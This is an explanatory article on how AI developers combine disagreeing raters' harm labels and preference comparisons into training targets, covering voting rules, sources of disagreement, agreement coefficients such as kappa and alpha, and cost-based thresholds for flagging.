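# Combining disagreeing raters' labels in AI safety and preference training data

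## Why raters disagree about harm and preference, and what an aggregation rule does

AI developers use raters' judgements to teach models which outputs are harmful and which are good. A rater is any person or model that judges an item, such as a crowdworker, a clinician or a second language model. Developers usually ask several raters about each item, and the raters often disagree. Developers therefore need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several raters' judgements of one item into a training target. Most teams take a majority vote. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found only three datasets that reported a probabilistic method instead.

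### One reply, three raters

DICES is a public dataset of conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. In one, the user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot answers kindly, talks about the wonders of nature and changes the subject to Mount Everest. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Millennial raters viewed this reply as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

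Suppose three raters judge the reply. One flags it (a flag is one rater's judgement that an item is harmful) and two clear it. What a model learns from the reply now depends on the rule:

| Rule | No flags | One flag | Two flags | Three flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag rule | harmless | **harmful** | harmful | harmful |
| Majority rule | harmless | **harmless** | harmful | harmful |
| Unanimity rule | harmless | **harmless** | harmless | harmful |
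| Agreement filter | harmless | **no label** | no label | harmful |
| Soft label (share harmful) | 0 | **1/3** | 2/3 | 1 |
| Pooled labels | 3 harmless examples | **1 harmful, 2 harmless** | 2 harmful, 1 harmless | 3 harmful examples |

The any-flag rule labels an item harmful if at least one rater flags it, and the unanimity rule does so only if every rater flags it. The majority rule gives an item the label that more than half of its raters chose. All three produce a hard label, a single class that becomes the training target. A soft label records the proportion of raters who chose each class. Pooled labels keep every rater's judgement as a separate training example.

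The agreement filter drops every item on which raters split. People easily confuse it with the unanimity rule, which labels an item harmful only if every rater does, because "we required all raters to agree" could describe either. The two produce different data. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents behave when an action carries risk, had three raters judge the safety of 84 agent actions. They agreed on 70 and split two to one on 14. An agreement filter would keep only the 70. With a plain harmful-or-harmless label, the unanimity rule would keep all 84 and label the 14 disputed actions harmless, including any that two of the three raters had flagged. Training on those labels would teach a model that disputed actions are safe, while the filtered data would give it no examples of them.

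*AURA-Eval* did neither of these things. Its team sent unresolved cases to reviewers who assigned the final label. That is adjudication: sending a split item to a more trusted reviewer, whose judgement becomes the label. (Klie and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any way of settling the final label, majority vote included.)

The flag share of an item is the proportion of the whole rater population that would flag it. It can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from a sample of raters. With three raters, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. DICES collected ratings from 123 raters per conversation, which gives a much closer estimate. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that a rule labels, or a model predicts, as harmful. Precision is the share of items labelled or predicted harmful that truly are. If a batch contains 100 truly harmful replies, and a rule marks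 80 replies as harmful and is right about 60 of them, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Both measures assume that an item can be truly harmful independently of what the raters said, which some researchers dispute.

### Harm labels and comparisons

The flat-Earth reply needs a harm label, which is a judgement about a single item. Developers use harm labels to train safety classifiers, which predict whether a new message is harmful. They use these classifiers as guardrails to check a chatbot's replies before they are sent.

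The other kind of data is the comparison. A rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores the quality of a response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A bias in the reward model can affect everything the chatbot writes, whereas a classifier's mistake blocks or passes one message.

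*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Any disagreement between two raters is a tie, so a "majority" label from the experts would depend on a tie-breaking convention for about half the data. In HelpSteer2, a widely used public dataset, three to five raters score each response separately from 1 to 5, and the preference is the difference between the scores. An agreement filter removed samples with high disagreement from the public release, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used the unfiltered judgements.

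Most of the rules for combining harm labels also work for comparisons. The any-flag rule doesn't carry over naturally, because a vote for one response is a vote against the other, and usually neither choice is the more cautious one.

### Four sources of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement into three categories. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses five, one of which is having the wrong kind of rater, such as a language model when the team wanted human preferences. Four sources matter most when choosing an aggregation rule, because each calls for a different fix.

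Some disagreement comes from **slips**, when raters misclick, tire or skim. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that raters contradicted their own earlier answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of that may reflect changes of mind or borderline cases. Majority voting is good at correcting slips. If three raters each err independently on 10% of items, the majority errs on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Giving raters feedback and retraining them also helps.

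That sum depends on raters making their errors independently. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes raters who scan for swear words to save time. Three raters with that habit will all miss the same politely worded insult, so a majority vote won't correct the error. Raters can also misread the task in the same way. In DICES, they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some judged the whole conversation and flagged safe replies because the user had been offensive. If enough raters do this, the majority label will be wrong too.

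**Unclear instructions or missing context.** Other DICES raters flagged replies in which the chatbot deflected a harmful remark without rejecting it, but the experts who wrote the reference labels called these replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues side with neither group because the policy never settled whether deflection is good enough. The instructions need to be rewritten, since adding raters would only measure the confusion more precisely.

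Raters can disagree even when the instructions are clear, because the item lacks information they need to label it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where a rater cannot tell whether the text is hateful without knowing who wrote it. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility, distinguish it from ambiguity, and recommend re-processing or filtering the data. An agreement filter is therefore reasonably well justified here. Identifying the cause of disagreement also matters to the raters. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large numbers of people, which does not fix ambiguous instructions.

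Tightening instructions can go too far, though. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell how a university team sought high agreement in classifying violence on television. The team achieved it, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

**Different thresholds on the same scale.** Two raters can rank ten replies identically from mild to vile and still flag different numbers of them, because one starts flagging earlier. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, put a number on this. For a single yes-or-no question the model reduces to

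log-odds that rater *j* flags comment *n* = θₙ − αⱼ

where θₙ is how hateful the comment is and αⱼ is the rater's personal threshold. *Rating the Raters* (2026) calls αⱼ "severity", which is confusing at first, since a rater with high severity flags less. A comment at θ = 0 draws a flag 73% of the time from a rater at α = −1 and 27% of the time from a rater at α = 1. Neither has made a mistake. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) fitted a fuller version that estimates the comments' scores and the raters' thresholds together, with a reliability of 94% for each. Once a team knows the thresholds it can correct for them.

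Without such a correction, the aggregation rule determines which rater's threshold the classifier will copy. For example, if three perfectly consistent raters flag anything above 3, 5 and 7 respectively on a harm scale from 0 to 10, the any-flag rule labels everything above 3 as harmful, the majority rule everything above 5, and the unanimity rule everything above 7.

Raters who hold **different values** don't share a scale. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies, and argues that arithmetic cannot resolve it. That seems right, because the midpoint between two philosophies of treatment may be a position that no clinician holds. The remedy is to decide whose judgement should count, or to use a target that preserves the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for subjective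 tasks too. That can work, but it moves the value judgement from the raters to whoever writes the guidelines. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the line between unclear wording and differing values is often blurry. Their example is a policy that outputs should encourage "a sense of brotherhood", which no one can clarify without taking a side.

The votes alone do not show which source caused a disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one rater had a different threshold or misread the post. Asking the raters helps distinguish the causes. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about why comments are toxic, raters reviewed and sorted their own disagreements. Outright errors made up 2% to 21% of them, depending on the question. Many of the others were between different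 but compatible answers, and most of the rest were subjective.

Comparisons show a similar pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found opposed preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after excluding ties and pairs where every rater's preference was slight. They then tagged the causes of disagreement in a sample from each dataset, allowing several per pair. They tagged verbosity in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Neither preference seems like a mistake. The tags are the researchers' own judgments, and their agreement with each other was only moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6), so the percentages are approximate.

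### A hidden truth or a spread of opinion

Is there a true label that the votes estimate, or is the spread of judgements itself the thing to learn?

The case for a true label is that a guardrail either blocks a message or lets it through, and a written policy defines which messages it should block. Each message therefore either breaks the policy or doesn't, and a rater can get this wrong. Kraus and Kroll accordingly define noise as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label". Klie and colleagues add that people can often easily tell that a label is incorrect even when nobody can name one correct label. Formally, each item has a hidden label *z*, each rater reports it with some error rate, and the task is to infer *z* from the reports. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) connects this to epistemic voting, the branch of voting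 theory that treats ballots as evidence about a fact.

On the opposing view, harm in a case like the flat-Earth reply consists in how people react to it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues argue that there may be no ground truth for toxic comments, and that the proportion of raters who find a comment toxic may be what is worth modelling. They call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise. Irreducible disagreement remains however much the team spends, and a model that learns only the winning label doesn't learn it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that aggregation also presents a value judgement as a fact and makes models overconfident where they should be least sure. The paper calls this a hypothesis, since its evidence covers one boundary in one dataset.

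The two views can give very different estimates from the same votes. Suppose harmful and harmless items are equally common and every rater is right 80% of the time. If one of three raters flags a reply, it is four times likelier to be harmless than harmful, so the probability of harm is 0.2, compared with a soft label of 0.33. If 30 of 100 raters flag it and a hidden truth exists, the odds that it is harmless are 4⁴⁰ to 1, which is practically certain. If the target is instead the spread of raters' judgments, the estimate is still about 0.30, with a standard error of roughly 0.05. Adding raters pushes the first estimate towards 0 or 1 but leaves the second about where it is. Collecting more votes therefore won't settle the disagreement, which is about what the number means.

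Kraus and Kroll argue that what disagreement means depends on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is error. Identifying sexist or political language draws on each rater's own experience and beliefs, so disagreement carries information. They also reject the extreme position that every judgement is equally valid, because any dataset contains some noise. Safety labelling is hard to place on this scale because it can involve both kinds of judgement. A rater may check one reply against a detailed list of banned chemicals, which is close to counting names, and then have to decide under the same policy whether it was decent of another reply to change the subject to Mount Everest.

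## Measuring agreement and finding the cause of a disagreement

Teams can rarely tell from one split vote why the raters disagreed, so they look at a few hundred votes by the same raters. They usually start by calculating a single number for how much the raters agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same judgement. Some of it is due to chance. If two raters each independently flag a random 5% of items and clear the rest, they will both clear 0.95² = 90.25% of items and both flag 0.05² = 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5% of items.

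Cohen's kappa takes out the luck:

kappa = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the raw agreement. Aₑ is the agreement expected from two raters who flag as often as these two did but choose their items at random. If one rater flags a share p of the items and the other flags a share q, then Aₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when their raw agreement equals Aₑ.

The table compares two batches of 1,000 items. In both, the raters split on 40.

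| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 20 | 480 |
| Both raters clear | 940 | 480 |
| Raters split | 40 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |

If the 40 splits divide evenly, each rater in the first batch flags 40 items. Then Aₑ = 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.9232, and kappa = 0.0368 / 0.0768 = 0.48. In the second batch each rater flags 500 items, so Aₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.46 / 0.5 = 0.92.

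Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the algebra behind the gap. Write δ for the share of items that both raters flag and ε for half the share on which they split. Then

kappa = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − δ − ε)

The first term is the proportion of one rater's flags that the other rater also made. When harm is rare, the second term is tiny, so kappa is roughly that proportion. In the first batch, kappa is 20/40 minus 0.02, or 0.48. The other rater did not make half of each rater's flags, but the raw figure obscured this because it included the 940 easy clearances.

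Kappa can be low when raw agreement is high, which some statisticians call a paradox. Artstein and Poesio defend the result, because raters who mark everything safe also reach high raw agreement, and reliability should mean that raters can tell the categories apart. Their argument seems right for safety labels, since the flagged items are the ones a classifier most needs to learn from.

Kappas from different datasets are hard to compare because kappa depends on how common harmful items are. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful items and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If half the items are harmful, their kappa is 0.78. If 2% are harmful, it is 0.42, even though the raters' error rates are the same. A team can therefore raise its kappa by putting more harmful items in the sample. *ToxiREX* reports an average kappa of 0.42 across six languages for whether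 a Reddit comment might be toxic. However, its raters saw only the threads that a language model had picked out as toxic, about 10% of the total. The same raters would probably have a lower kappa on unfiltered threads.

Rare harm also makes the estimate less precise. Only 60 of the 1,000 items received any flag, so the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.48 is wide, from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The interval for the kappa of 0.92 runs from about 0.90 to 0.94. If a team rewrites its instructions and kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.60 on a fresh batch of the same size, the increase could easily be due to chance.

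### More raters, missing ratings and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa needs two raters who both judged every item. Fleiss's kappa handles three or more raters by counting the pairs that agree on each item. If two of three raters flag an item, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item's agreement score is 1/3.

Although Fleiss's measure is also called kappa, it calculates chance agreement from one flag rate pooled across all raters, while Cohen's uses each rater's own rate. Cohen's kappa therefore partly discounts disagreement that arises because one rater flags more than the other. Suppose one rater flags 400 of 1,000 items and the other flags 100 of those same 400. Cohen's kappa is 0.29, and the pooled version is 0.20. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled version when a team wants to know whether other raters would reproduce the labels. They add that the difference is usually small and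 shrinks as the number of raters grows.

Krippendorff's alpha covers most of the remaining cases:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared distance between two judgements of the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared distance between two judgements drawn at random from the whole dataset. For harmful-or-harmless labels, the distance is 0 if the judgements match and 1 if they don't, and alpha is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa (both are 0.479 in the rare-harm batch). On an ordered scale, the distance grows with the gap between ratings, so a 1 against a 2 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing. Any item with at least two judgements is included, while an item with only one is excluded because there is no second judgement to compare it with.

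Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four raters, 12 items and 7 of the 48 ratings missing. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.743 if the five categories are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Alpha rises because three quarters of the mismatches are between neighbouring categories. A team that reports alpha should therefore also report which distance between categories it used.

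| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, both judged every item, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more raters, same number per item, unordered labels | Fleiss's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa (Cohen's kappa with distances) or alpha |
| Any number of raters, missing ratings or an ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha |

### What a reliability figure cannot show

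High agreement doesn't mean the labels are right. Two raters who both scan for swear words could have a kappa close to 1. Artstein and Poesio point out that witnesses can share a prejudice and all be wrong. Experts who have worked together for years may also agree because they know the project's goals, while new raters with the same written instructions might disagree.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In the rare-harm batch, kappa is 0.48 whether the 40 splits come from two careless raters who each flagged 20 items by mistake or from two careful raters, one of whom is stricter and flagged all 40 disputed items.

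The direction of the splits is an easy clue to check. If nearly all of them go the same way, the raters probably have different thresholds. Splits in both directions are harder to interpret, because both slips and conflicting values produce them. Breaking agreement down by topic and label also helps. In a chapter on the subject, Artstein warns that overall coefficients can mask differences between raters and between easy and difficult items, and argues for using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme. For example, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found that in HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, raters split on 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive but only 35.5% of those labelled normal.

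### Cut-offs, and why they fit subjective tasks badly

Two conventions for interpreting agreement scores are common. Landis and Koch's 1977 scale counts 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. Krippendorff's stricter convention for content analysis (the systematic coding of texts) counts anything above 0.8 as good and allows tentative conclusions from 0.67, though he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". A kappa of 0.48 is therefore moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's convention. Artstein and Poesio admit that deciding what level is adequate is "little more than a black art".

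A more basic problem with subjective tasks is that agreement can be low even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose half the items in a dataset have a flag share of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and every rater reports a considered view without error. Two random raters agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the items. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.36. Training or quality control could raise it to 0.67 only by changing the raters' opinions. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that low agreement need not mean low-quality data, and that pushing raters towards consensus on a divisive topic doesn't make their safety judgements more correct.

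The cut-offs also don't predict how well a model will learn. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models could learn from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random, but had trouble with fairly consistent labels if the disagreements followed a pattern. A model can learn a pattern in the raters' errors, whereas random errors average out.

Artstein and Poesio still want a minimum level of agreement, arguing that labels nobody can reproduce may not measure anything. This is reasonable when a written policy is supposed to settle each case. When the policy asks raters for their own sense of what is offensive, it makes more sense to compare how often they disagree with each other to how often each rater contradicts themselves.

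### Working through the possible causes

Measuring that self-contradiction is the first diagnostic step, and it only requires giving some items to the same rater twice. Suppose raters reverse themselves on a share s of repeated harmful-or-harmless items. Two raters with identical views would then also disagree on a share s, purely through slips. If their settled views differ on a share d of the items, the disagreement to expect is s + d(1 − 2s), which gives

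d = (observed disagreement − s) / (1 − 2s)

If raters contradict themselves on 10% of items and disagree with each other on 30%, d is 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%. If both rates are 25%, d is zero, and nothing suggests that the raters hold different views. The formula assumes that slips are equally likely on every item, which is optimistic. Zhang, Guo and colleagues note that a rater may answer differently each time on a borderline comment, partly because the scale has no option for "slightly toxic". Repeating an item after a few minutes tests the rater's memory, and repeating it after a year may record a change of mind, so a gap of days or weeks is probably best.

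The next check uses items with known answers, to catch raters who consistently misread the task and whom the repeat test therefore misses. It is hard to find items whose answers really are known. One version of DICES has 350 conversations, each of which also has a label from trust-and-safety experts, who typically write the rating guidelines. Wang and colleagues found that the crowd's majority differed from the expert label on 34% of them. The crowd said safe and the experts unsafe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts called exactly half the conversations unsafe, and the crowd matched their labels 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The experts marked one conversation about Fourth of July fireworks unsafe, treating fireworks as regulated goods, although firework laws differ between US states. A rater who disagrees with that label hasn't necessarily done anything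 wrong, so check items should come from cases that the policy plainly decides.

Some signs of carelessness can be detected without knowing the correct labels. The DICES team flagged 19 of its 123 raters as unreliable for working unusually fast, calling many conversations nonsensical, or giving every conversation the same answers. Wang and colleagues excluded these raters from their analysis. Filtering on such behavior is safer than dropping raters for disagreeing with the majority, which would also remove careful people with unusual views.

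If the raters are consistent and pass the checks, the team can ask for their reasons. DICES raters ticked reasons for each unsafe rating. The experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, in 24.6% of conversations and the crowd in 11.6%, so the two groups were apparently looking for different things. The two groups cited breaches of policy-specific guidelines about equally often, but mostly in different conversations. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.70 for political content. This suggests that either the guidelines were unclear or the crowd lacked background the experts had. Wang and colleagues think the second is more likely, since company policies may depend on information that crowdworkers never see.

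The team can test either explanation by rewriting the instruction or supplying the missing context, then having raters judge again. If disagreement falls, the wording or the missing context was at least part of the cause. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a study in which people changed their judgement of most comments once they saw more of the background. The second round needs fresh items and raters who work separately. Artstein and Poesio report that, for a valid test, Krippendorff requires at least three raters, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Teams often break the independence condition by letting raters discuss hard cases. Discussion may well improve the labels, but the resulting agreement doesn't show that anyone else could reproduce them from the instructions.

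Comparing groups of raters comes last because a gap between groups is hard to interpret until slips and the effects of bad instructions have been removed from the data. The comparison is between agreement within each group and agreement across groups. If raters agree more within their own group, they may share a threshold or a set of values, or one group may have understood the instructions differently.

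### Three attempts to identify the cause

*ToxiREX* asked the raters why they disagreed. Three experts first answered a series of questions about what each English comment implied. They then reviewed their answers alongside each other's, corrected their own mistakes and chose a cause for each remaining disagreement, settling differences by vote and discussion.

The error figures of 2% to 21% are shares of all the comments checked, including those on which the raters agreed. Errors varied far more between questions as a share of the disagreements. The raters agreed on 55% of comments when asked whether the implied statement was positive, neutral or negative, and errors explained another 21%, nearly half of the disagreements. They agreed on only 34% when asked whether it concerned the past, present or future, and errors alone explained just 4%. Most of the other disagreements on that question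 were between answers that the raters accepted as equally correct. One aggregation rule for the whole dataset would therefore treat different problems the same way. A majority vote suits the first question reasonably well, but it would often discard a correct answer on the second.

The evidence is limited, though. It covers 47 of 499 English comments, and the raters had already agreed that all 47 had a toxic implication, so it doesn't explain disagreement about whether a comment is toxic, where kappa for English was 0.35. The raters were also judging their own work, and it is easier to call a colleague's answer defensible than to admit a mistake.

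Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's policy from the labels alone, because people are often poor at reporting how they reached a decision and a language model's written reasoning may not match how it arrived at its answer. For BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and chatbot responses, they listed 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and used software to mark which ones each text contained. They then fitted a simple model to each rater's labels. One version gives every concept a weight that can only push the prediction towards unsafe. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if it contains A and B". Comparing two raters' fitted models should reveal where their policies differ. To test the method, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference.

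Before fitting anything, Oesterling and colleagues compared five language models as raters and found that each pair gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the BeaverTails samples. This is raw disagreement, so how serious it is depends on how often the models flagged samples. If each model flagged half of them, kappa would be between 0.6 and 0.8. If each flagged a tenth, kappa would be between slightly below zero and 0.44. The researchers also suggest that relabelling BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. They extrapolated this from the models' disagreement, relying on earlier findings that people disagree with each other more than models do on safety tasks.

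On the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, the fitted models reproduced the five raters' labels 71% to 83% of the time. Their error rate of 17% to 29% is higher than the 10–20% rate at which the raters conflicted, so some apparent differences in policy could be errors in the fit. To guard against this in a later comparison of groups, the researchers checked that the rules unique to one group mostly applied to items on which the groups actually disagreed.

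The method is most convincing when it finds a rule that someone can read and recognise. On DICES, it exposed the raters who were judging the user instead of the chatbot. It also found raters who flagged replies that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, although the experts had called those replies safe and the policy didn't clearly cover them. A person still has to decide whether such a rule reflects a misreading, a gap in the policy or different values. The method reveals little about random slips, because they don't follow a rule.

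*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared the words that HateXplain's raters had highlighted to justify their labels. It used posts that some raters labeled hateful and others offensive, with none choosing normal. These made up 42.6% of the test set posts on which raters disagreed. For each pair of raters, the study calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of words both raters highlighted divided by the number at least one of them highlighted. If one rater highlights four words and the other highlights three of those plus a new one, the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words.

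The study argues that inattentive raters would have marked different words, so these raters probably read the same content but applied different thresholds when labelling it. The words marked by pairs who chose the same label overlapped no more than those marked by pairs who chose different labels (0.568 on average, against 0.586, a difference well within chance). This is consistent with the study's explanation, but also with others. Many hateful posts contain one obvious slur, which a careful reader would highlight, but so would a rater who only scans for slurs or one who was never told clearly where offence ends and hate begins. The overlap is good evidence that the raters looked at the post, but it doesn't show whether their labels differed because of their values, a shortcut or a vague definition.

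## Choosing how many raters must flag an item

When a written policy determines whether an item is harmful, each rater's vote is evidence about the correct label, and the team has to decide how many flags are enough to label the item harmful. Klie and colleagues found that 46% of the dataset papers that had to combine several raters' labels didn't state a rule for doing so, and 34% reported a majority vote.

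### Recall and false alarms at each threshold

Suppose *n* raters judge every item, and the team labels an item harmful if at least *k* of them flag it. Each rater flags a truly harmful item with probability *r* (the rater's recall) and a harmless one with probability *f* (the rater's false-alarm rate). If the raters err independently, the chance that exactly *j* of them flag a harmful item is

C(n, j) × rʲ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ

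where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* raters out of *n*. The recall of the rule is the sum of these chances from j = k up to j = n. The same sum with *f* in place of *r* gives the rule's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that end up labelled harmful. For three raters:

| Rule | k | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 1 | 1 − (1 − r)³ | 1 − (1 − f)³ |
| Majority | 2 | 3r²(1 − r) + r³ | 3f²(1 − f) + f³ |
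| Unanimity | 3 | r³ | f³ |

Doctors use the same formulas to combine diagnostic tests, and call the any-flag rule "believe the positive" and the unanimity rule "believe the negative". Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, count 256 ways to turn three yes-or-no results into one. If the raters are equally accurate and independent, only the number of flags matters, so a team needs to consider only rules that set a minimum number of flags.

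In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 items, 5% are harmful, and each of three raters flags 80% of the harmful items and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | One rater | Any-flag | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items labelled harmful (of 500) | 400 | 496 | 448 | 256 |
| Harmless items labelled harmful (of 9,500) | 950 | 2,574 | 266 | 10 |
| Recall | 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| Precision | 30% | 16% | 63% | 96% |

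The majority rule is better than a single rater on both measures. The any-flag rule misses only 4 harmful items, but about five in six of the items it labels harmful are harmless. The unanimity rule's harmful labels are nearly all correct, but it misses almost half of the harmful items.

### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

The choice between these rules depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If an item has probability *p* of being harmful, labelling it harmless costs pM on average, and labelling it harmful costs (1 − p)F. The harmful label is therefore cheaper when

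M / F > (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is the number of harmless items for every harmful one among items with the same votes. Sorting the 10,000 items by their flags gives the break-even points:

| Flags | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm | Break-even M / F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6,926 | 0.06% | 1,731 |
| 1 | 48 | 2,308 | 2% | 48 |
| 2 | 192 | 256 | 43% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 256 | 10 | 96% | 0.04 |

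An item with a single flag has only a 2% chance of being harmful, so the any-flag rule is best only if a miss is more than about 48 times as bad as a false alarm. The majority rule is best when a miss is between 1.3 and 48 times as bad, and the unanimity rule when it is between 0.04 and 1.3 times as bad. If a miss is more than 1,731 times as bad, labeling every item as harmful is best, and the team doesn't need raters.

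Few teams could estimate M / F exactly, but they only need to know which band it falls in. A guardrail that lets through working instructions for a nerve agent surely does more than 48 times the damage of one that blocks a chemistry student's question. The same claim is much harder to defend when the guardrail lets through a mild insult. A team that labels both kinds of harm should probably use a different threshold for each.

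With other raters the break-even points move. If π is the share of items that are harmful, then after *j* flags from *n* raters

(1 − p) / p = (1 − π) / π × (f / r)ʲ × ((1 − f) / (1 − r))ⁿ⁻ʲ

In the example this is 19 × (1/8)ʲ × 4.5³⁻ʲ. Changing one rater's vote from clear to flag divides the break-even ratio by 8 × 4.5 = 36, which is why the bands are so wide. A team can estimate *r* and *f* from items with known answers. More generally, Bachmann and colleagues point out that the best voting rule for recovering a true label depends on how the raters err.

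### More raters, and rarer harm

Under the any-flag rule, every extra rater adds another chance of a false alarm. In the example, the first rater finds 400 harmful items and raises 950 false alarms. The second adds 80 harmful items and 855 false alarms, and the third adds 16 and 769. The pattern is milder in breast screening. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first radiologist's recalls found 616 cancers and produced 2,312 false alarms among 99,013 women. A second radiologist's extra recalls found 82 more cancers and produced 530 more false alarms. That is 3.8 false alarms per cancer for the first radiologist's recalls and 6.5 for the second's extra recalls.

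With five raters in the worked example, the any-flag rule would label 41% of harmless items harmful, and with ten raters 65%. The break-even ratio for a lone flag would rise from 48 with three raters to 974 with five, because the other four raters have cleared the item. A team that adds raters should therefore raise *k* as well. Requiring two flags out of five gives a recall of 99.3%, about the same as any-flag with three raters, with 774 false alarms instead of 2,574, but it needs 50,000 judgements instead of 30,000. Under the unanimity rule, adding raters lowers recall, which falls to 33% with five.

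The same arithmetic skews labels when some items have more raters than others. Under the any-flag rule, a harmless item with five raters is more likely to be labelled harmful than one with three.

The share of harmful items matters just as much. If only 0.5% of the items were harmful, the break-even ratio for a lone flag would be 504, and the precision of the any-flag rule would be under 2%. If half were harmful, as might happen when testers deliberately provoke a chatbot, the ratio would be 2.5 and the precision 79%. A threshold that suits such a batch can therefore be a bad choice for ordinary traffic. Böttcher and colleagues recommend requiring all tests to be positive when a disease is rare, because false positives are then the main source of error, and accepting any positive when it is common, because missed cases are. That advice is sound if the two errors are about equally bad. When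 a harm is both rare and catastrophic, its rarity is a reason for a higher threshold but its severity is a reason for a lower one, so the team has to calculate the ratio.

Teams can save money by asking raters one at a time and stopping once the result is certain. Böttcher and colleagues show that this method, called series testing, has the same recall and false-alarm rate as asking everyone at once. In the example, the unanimity rule would need 11,765 judgements instead of 30,000, because the first rater clears most items and those need no further votes. The majority rule would need 21,870 and the any-flag rule 26,365. Later raters should not see the earlier votes, or their errors will stop being independent. Stopping early also means the team doesn't collect the votes it would need for a soft label.

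### Raters who miss the same items

The theory behind majority voting goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter independently has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above 1/2, then a majority becomes more accurate as voters join, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote. With that deciding vote set aside, the others are tied. The deciding voter is wrong and both newcomers are right with probability (1 − p)p², while the deciding voter is right and both newcomers are wrong with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever *p* is above 1/2, so adding the two voters makes the majority more accurate.

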